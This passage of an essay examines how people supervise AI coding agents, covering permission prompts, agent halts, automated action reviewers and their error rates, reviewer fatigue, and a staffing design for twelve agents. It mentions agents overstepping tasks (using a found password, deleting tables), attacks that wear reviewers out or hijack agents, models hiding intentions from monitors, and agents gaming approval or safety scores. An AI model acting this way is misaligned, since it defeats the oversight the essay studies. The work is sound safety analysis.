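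People outside the software industry seem more reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. In 81 percent of these rules, they required the assistant to ask each time. When it asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two thirds of them, yet they felt highly in control.

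### Prompts, plans and halts

According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its permission prompts. The rejection rate for plans is high enough that users are evidently still willing to object to what the agent wants to do.

The difference may lie partly in what triggers each request. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation page *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. These prompts appear even when the agent sees no problem, so a prompt is not a sign of danger. A halt that the agent chooses is some evidence that something needs attention, though that evidence is only as reliable as the agent's judgment.

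A plan is more like a halt than a permission prompt because it comes up less often, it concerns the whole task, and the user can usually judge it without working out what a command does. The contrast between 39 and 3 percent therefore suggests that people pay more attention to requests that are rarer and more meaningful.

Users who reject plans more often than permission prompts don't necessarily read the prompts less carefully, because plans may be wrong more often. An agent can misunderstand a task in many ways, while most commands it runs are harmless. Users may also reject a plan as a way of asking for changes. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues more often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) than because it was about to run a risky command (34 percent). If misunderstandings are more common than risky commands, a user who reads plans and prompts equally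 carefully will still reject far more plans.

Yan's experiment tested more directly whether people answer better when they get fewer requests. One group had to decide whether to approve each of 18 actions. For another group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds in the first, perhaps because the remaining requests were harder to judge. But they blocked only 54 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60 percent in the first group.

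That difference may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that cutting the number of requests improved people's decisions. The test was mild, since 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone. Approving an action beyond the task also wasn't always a mistake. Most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

People may also give a meaningful question their full attention and then defer to the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The option the agent favored was chosen at random, and the analysts went with it 86 percent of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it about half the time. When an agent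 halts to ask a question, a developer who reads it carefully and accepts the agent's recommendation may still be adding little judgment.

Scrutiny of larger pieces of work can fade over months as well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between their first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

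Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than well-earned trust, because people who had learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. But the drop in comments is weak evidence for habituation. Reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if every reviewer read each line. The agents also received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

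### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes Anthropic's usage data from early 2026. The share of sessions run with full automatic approval rose from about 20 percent among new users to more than 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent.

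Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that the default settings required approval for every action, so part of the shift may be users adjusting the product to give the agent the independence they prefer.

More frequent interruptions suggest that experienced users are still watching the agent, since someone who had stopped watching would have little reason to interrupt. But the interruptions don't show that these users catch as many problems as they would by approving each action. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption also works only if the user notices the problem in time. It can stop an agent that is slowly building the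 wrong feature, but probably not a command that deletes a database in a second.

Watching agents is even harder when one person runs several. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a company blog post about Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that interactive Claude sessions were idle about 80 percent of the time, waiting for a person to answer. Anthropic's staff use the classifier by default, so most of this waiting probably wasn't for permission prompts. The agents may have had questions, or may have finished and needed a new task. One engineer compared the job to minding small children, who can sound just as upset about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger.

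## Which andon remedies carry over to AI agents

Toyota's team leaders can answer a call every few minutes because most pulls don't stop the line, answering is their main job, and the plant keeps removing the causes of the calls. Software developers have built rough counterparts to these for AI agents, usually without mentioning Toyota. The closest counterpart to a team leader is a second AI model that reviews an agent's riskier actions, so that a person rarely has to.

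### Carrying on while help comes

An agent can imitate Toyota's fixed-position stop by sending its question and continuing with reversible work. Claude Code already gives the agent more freedom with such work. Its auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automated checks. Anthropic says the agent can edit files inside the project without these checks because the user can review the edits later through version control.

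Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, rank the actions an agent doesn't need by whether someone can undo them and how far their effects reach. They use the ranking to score software that restricts agents. The last column here applies it to an agent that is waiting for an answer:

| Action | Harm weight | Continue while waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | 1 | Yes |
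| Reversible, affects someone else | 3 | Only while it is still reversible |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | 9 | No |
| Irreversible, affects someone else or moves money | 27 | No |

In one of their test tasks, an assistant reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent order from 1,100 to 1,200. A mistaken change belongs in the second row because the user can reverse it only until the bank sends the payment. For an agent, the counterpart of Toyota's fixed point is the last moment when somebody can undo the step, and that moment can pass before anyone reads the agent's question.

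An agent may also misjudge which steps are reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which the user had asked for a particular command and Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. One command ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. The other updated a database and deleted three of its tables. The paper's system runs a command in isolation, reports what changed, and then decides whether to allow it. It blocked both commands, and its median decision took 3.2 seconds. A trial run can't show what an email or a payment will do, though, because neither reaches its recipient.

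Even reversible work can be wasted if the agent is guessing at the answer it is waiting for. In the experiment by Gulati and colleagues, agents that learned their real goal halfway through a task did little better than agents that never learned it. A waiting agent should therefore work only on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

Toyota's workers also have a painted line that shows when they have fallen behind. A fixed rule for agents, such as "escalate after 20 iterations", is a poor substitute. It interrupts a task that needs 50 attempts and leaves an agent stuck too long on one that should take five. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests scaling the rule to the task, such as halting when test scores haven't improved over the last fifth of the allotted attempts.

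The guide also suggests halting when the estimated chance of success falls below 90 percent for a medical agent, or 50 percent for one that summarizes text. The formula for an optimal threshold gives 90 percent if a miss is nine times as bad as a false halt, and 50 percent if the two are equally bad. Many medical mistakes seem far more than nine times as bad as a false halt.

### A reviewer that doesn't tire

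Auto mode is now the starting mode in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It answers permission prompts, so it relieves the supervisor of those and not of the agent's own questions. It works in three steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do commands that a narrow rule of the user's allows.
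2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier has two stages. A quick filter answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the system:

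| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, such as using a password it happened to find. Like a higher threshold, the second stage removes most false blocks but lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. But it also improves d′, from about 2.9 to 3.6 if we combine the first two columns, because the model can reason for longer. With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17 percent could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

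Most blocks are probably still false. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 checks would produce 83 correct blocks and about 400 false ones, so only 17 percent of the blocks would be correct. A person might start to ignore such a reviewer, but the agent can't, because the software enforces every block. The agent is told the reason and instructed to find a safer route, so a false block usually leads to one more attempt and takes none of the supervisor's time. The approver in *Shall We Approve?* worked the same way. After it blocked the database command, the agent backed up the data and ran only the part it needed.

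After its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the program ends. If the classifier wrongly blocked actions at random 0.4 percent of the time, it would take about 5,000 checks to produce 20 blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen. Three in a row therefore suggests that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake, and either is a good reason to call a person.

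OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. The agent took 9,280 of them within a sandbox, where they needed no approval. Under manual approval, the user would have been prompted for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and blocked seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

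Another model can also handle an agent's own halts. In *AgentCollab* (2026), a smaller model that judges itself stuck hands the work to a larger one for a limited number of steps, and the limit rises if the smaller model keeps getting stuck. Claude Code most often stops over a choice between two workable approaches, and a stronger model could probably settle many of those choices. But it can't supply a missing password, and it may guess wrong about what the user wants.

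### Who checks the reviewer

Outside tests of auto mode produced worse results than Anthropic's own figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 81 percent. In November, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found a newer version wrong about 32 of 76 actions, counting both authorized and unauthorized actions. Neither figure estimates the error rate in everyday use, because both tests concentrate on the limits of the user's permission.

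Anthropic also found its own classifier weakest on these limits. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Telling the checker explicitly what the user has authorized helps, according to the title of the November paper.

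Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. In one, the classifier missed 12 percent of synthetic attacks supplied by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. In another, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But Anthropic reports that such attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against its latest models without auto mode, so that test shows very little about what the classifier adds.

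A supervisor who relies on an automated reviewer sees its false blocks but not its misses, because a dangerous action it approves just runs. Someone therefore has to check a sample of approved actions, and the sample should show both kinds of error. Sharma and colleagues found two defenses that left almost the same amount of unneeded access open, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks under one than under the other. A reviewer can also look strict partly because it blocks actions the task requires.

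A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal framework in which software checks each of an agent's actions against written terms approved by a responsible person. It suggests that any checker that learns from experience should use a different model from the agent's. That checker could restrict the agent or call for help but never extend the agent's authority, so it might fail to stop a bad action but couldn't permit a forbidden one.

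Using a different model as the reviewer helps only with mistakes the two models don't share. Suppose the agent misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and the reviewer misses 17 percent. If their mistakes are independent, 1.7 percent get past both. If the reviewer also misses everything the agent misses, 10 percent do. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox and a harmful request may look harmless.

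### Matching halts to the people available

Toyota hires enough team leaders to answer the calls. A software team with a fixed number of people can instead limit how many requests reach them. The limit should be a count rather than a percentage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an escalation percentage doesn't define an operating policy without the expected number of cases sent to humans. The best escalation rates in Turan's simulation, 64 to 72 percent, meant 80 to 90 reviews because there were only 125 actions. At the same rates, 10,000 actions would require at least 6,400 reviews.

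*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If requests exceed that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The framework from Blycha and colleagues also governs the escalation rate, by narrowing the agent's authority or requiring a second approver when there is a flood of escalations.

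Requiring a second approver doubles the work when supervisors already have too much, since 30 requests then need 60 reviews. Narrowing the agent's authority reduces their work only if the software refuses the newly forbidden actions outright. If the agent must ask about them instead, supervisors get even more requests.

Pausing agents seems the best response, because it reduces requests without making any agent more reluctant to halt. Toyota's small repair area worked in a similar way, because the line stopped when the area was full. A cap on halts, like a fee, would suppress warranted halts along with false ones.

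A budget also delays an attacker who wears the reviewer out on purpose, though the attacker can still outlast it. Turan simulated one malicious action buried among harmless ones, with a reviewer who stays reliable for 25 reviews. A guard that escalated 88 percent of routine actions let the attack through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26 percent kept the reviewer reliable for about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 the attack's success rate had reached the maximum for the stricter guard.

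### Removing the cause or the signal

According to Anthropic, when auto mode keeps blocking the same destination, the classifier usually lacks context. By default it treats only the current project as trusted, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. The user can fix this by describing that storage in the settings in plain English. Claude Code lists recent blocks, and after several of them it offers to draft the description.

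Telling the classifier that a storage destination belongs to the company is like showing workers which scratches matter. The classifier still checks every upload, but the added information raises d′. Clicking "don't ask again" also ends the interruptions, but it removes the check. Anthropic reports that about 62 percent of users have either clicked it for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission prompts. Even a narrow allow rule can be risky, because it may match a command whose last few words make it destructive. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, and users can set it to suspend all of those for shell commands.

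A supervisor can remove the causes of many of the agent's own halts in the same way. If an agent often stops because it lacks a password, someone can give it a limited account of its own. If it asks every week which test suite to run, the answer belongs in the project's instructions, because an answer left in a chat window will probably be needed again.

Blycha and colleagues would automate part of this. When a person consistently approves some type of action, the software would propose changing the agent's terms, and after one approval the agent would no longer have to ask. But a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warned, so someone other than the usual approver should check a sample of past cases before accepting the change.

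### Feedback without blame

A team leader's friendly reaction to a mistaken pull can encourage a worker for months, but thanking an agent has no lasting effect unless someone records the feedback where the agent will use it. The developer can add examples of good and bad halts to the agent's instructions, or change the reward in its next round of training.

Training is the more powerful method and the easier one to get wrong. If an overloaded supervisor dismissed half of all halts unread, and a developer treated every dismissal as proof of a false halt, the agent would learn that even correct halts are penalized. It would then stop halting, much as workers in an understaffed plant stop pulling the cord because nobody comes.

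Careless approval also distorts training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as success, training can favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The agent would get better at obtaining approval while giving the supervisor less to judge by. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping safety monitors' scores out of agents' training rewards because an agent could likewise learn to satisfy the monitor instead of behaving safely.

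Feedback on halts should therefore come from people with time to examine them properly. They might review 30 randomly chosen halts a month and ask whether each was reasonable given the evidence the agent had then. A reasonable halt that turned out to be unnecessary should carry no penalty, much as a good team leader accepts a mistaken pull. Such feedback can work, as Trinh and colleagues showed with their reward scheme for agents' questions.

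### Counting in both directions

The number of halts alone is ambiguous, as the opposite targets at Oshawa and Virginia Mason showed. Planted test cases help because whoever plants them knows the right answer in advance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using them to measure both missed halts and false ones. A tester might delete a file and then ask an agent to summarize it, to see whether the agent reports the problem. To measure false halts, the tester can include tasks with an oddity that looks alarming but is harmless.

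For supervisors, the planted case is a request they should refuse. Reid and colleagues would compare how many of these requests people catch under a normal workload with how many they catch when they have enough time. The difference would show the effect of overload, which nobody has measured directly for supervisors of AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

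A few planted cases are too few to show how reliable a supervisor is. One who catches five out of five could still be missing up to 45 percent in the long run. With 30 out of 30, the limit is about 10 percent. The cases also have to look like ordinary work, and the software must keep an approved one from taking effect, as in Anthropic's experiment.

Normal work produces other signs. If people spend less time on each request while approving just as many, or rarely open the evidence that comes with it, they may have stopped reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues caution that tracking these signs is workplace surveillance. Managers could use the data to rate employees, who might then leave requests open for an extra minute without reading them.

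### How agents differ from assembly workers

Eight workers on a line notice different things. If each has a 50 percent chance of spotting a defect and they judge independently, at least one will spot it 99.6 percent of the time. Eight copies of one model with the same information may all miss it together, so eight agents may catch few more defects than one would.

Copies of an agent can also raise the same false alarm. If a package server goes down for a minute, 40 agents may send 40 halts with one cause. Software can group these so that the supervisor answers only once. It should also count them as one halt when it measures precision. However, a halt with a different, more serious cause may contain the same error message and end up in the group. The supervisor should therefore open a few halts from each large group, starting with any in which the next step is irreversible.

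The number of agents per person varies. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who usually runs three or four sessions at once. That is about the size of a team at Georgetown, but he has his own work to do and checks in only when needed. He also once left an agent running from ten at night until five in the morning, when a question at eleven would have waited until he got up.

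Nothing forces a supervisor to answer an agent promptly, even during the day. A waiting agent is silent and holds up only its own task, whereas an unanswered andon pull soon stops a whole segment of the line. The supervisor also has to work out what the agent was doing, so Reid and colleagues recommend a standard handoff form with the goal, the task and the relevant context.

Two differences favor agents. A paused agent costs very little and doesn't get bored or resentful, so a team can let it wait. A developer can also use a single update to change how readily every agent halts, while a plant manager would have to retrain hundreds of workers and win their trust. The developer can replay last month's cases before releasing the update to count how many halts it would add or remove, but a bad update spreads just as fast as a good one.

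### A design for twelve agents

Suppose a software team runs 12 coding agents. One developer answers their requests in the morning and another in the afternoon, so each request has one named owner. The first four rows of the table use the proportions that Trębacz and colleagues give for OpenAI, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Stage | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Actions the agents take | 20,000 |
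| Actions outside the sandbox, which an automated reviewer checks | 1,440 |
| Actions the reviewer blocks | 14 |
| Blocked actions that reach the developer | 6 |
| Halts the agents trigger themselves | 40 |
| Halts left after a stronger model answers what it can | 24 |
| Halts left after software groups those with the same cause | 16 |
| Actions that always need a person | 4 |
| Planted test cases | 2 |
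| **Requests the developer answers** | **28** |

At five minutes each, the 28 requests take two people a combined two hours and 20 minutes. If eight of the 16 halts and one of the six blocked actions needed a person, precision for these 22 requests is 41 percent. That is just above the level at which people in experiments by Getty and colleagues still responded quickly to most warnings.

The four actions that always need a person might be changes to production systems and messages to people outside the team. Engineers at two of the companies Vorwerck describes didn't let auto mode send messages or comments to other people. The rule has to cover every way of performing the action. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push", which publishes code, won't match the same command with an option between "git" and "push".

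These fixed approvals matter because the automated reviewer will miss some dangerous actions. If one in 1,000 of the actions it checks is dangerous and it misses 17 percent of those, one gets through about every four days. Reading 20 randomly chosen approvals a day would catch only about one in 70 of the missed actions. The developers would do better to spend that time reviewing approved actions that nobody can undo.

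The team sets its limit at 36 requests a day, or three hours of work. If an update made the agents three times as likely to halt, the developers would face about 60 requests a day, or five hours of work. Pausing six of the 12 agents would bring this down to about 31 requests, and the other six could still halt whenever they saw a reason to. Overnight, agents do only reversible work and save their questions, which count toward the next day's limit.

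Each week the agents also attempt 20 tasks with an obstacle that only a person could clear and 20 with a harmless oddity. Software scores these, so they take up none of the developers' time. Together with the ordinary counts, they separate inflation from other changes:

| Weekly sign | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More halts per task, lower precision, more halts over harmless oddities | Halt inflation | Undo the last change to the model or its instructions |
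| More halts per task, same precision | More real problems, or fewer hidden ones | Remove the most common causes |
| Fewer halts per task, more planted obstacles passed in silence | Agents have become too reluctant | Check for a penalty or instruction that discourages halts |
| Same number of halts, quicker answers, more planted cases missed | Developers are tired or no longer believe the halts | Run fewer agents and change who is on duty |

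The team should judge these signs over weeks. With 110 requests in a week, measured precision can move by about nine percentage points by chance alone. The developers see only about 40 planted cases in four weeks, and catching 36 of them is consistent with a true catch rate from 77 to 96 percent. But if halts suddenly triple after an update, the team can withdraw the update the same day.
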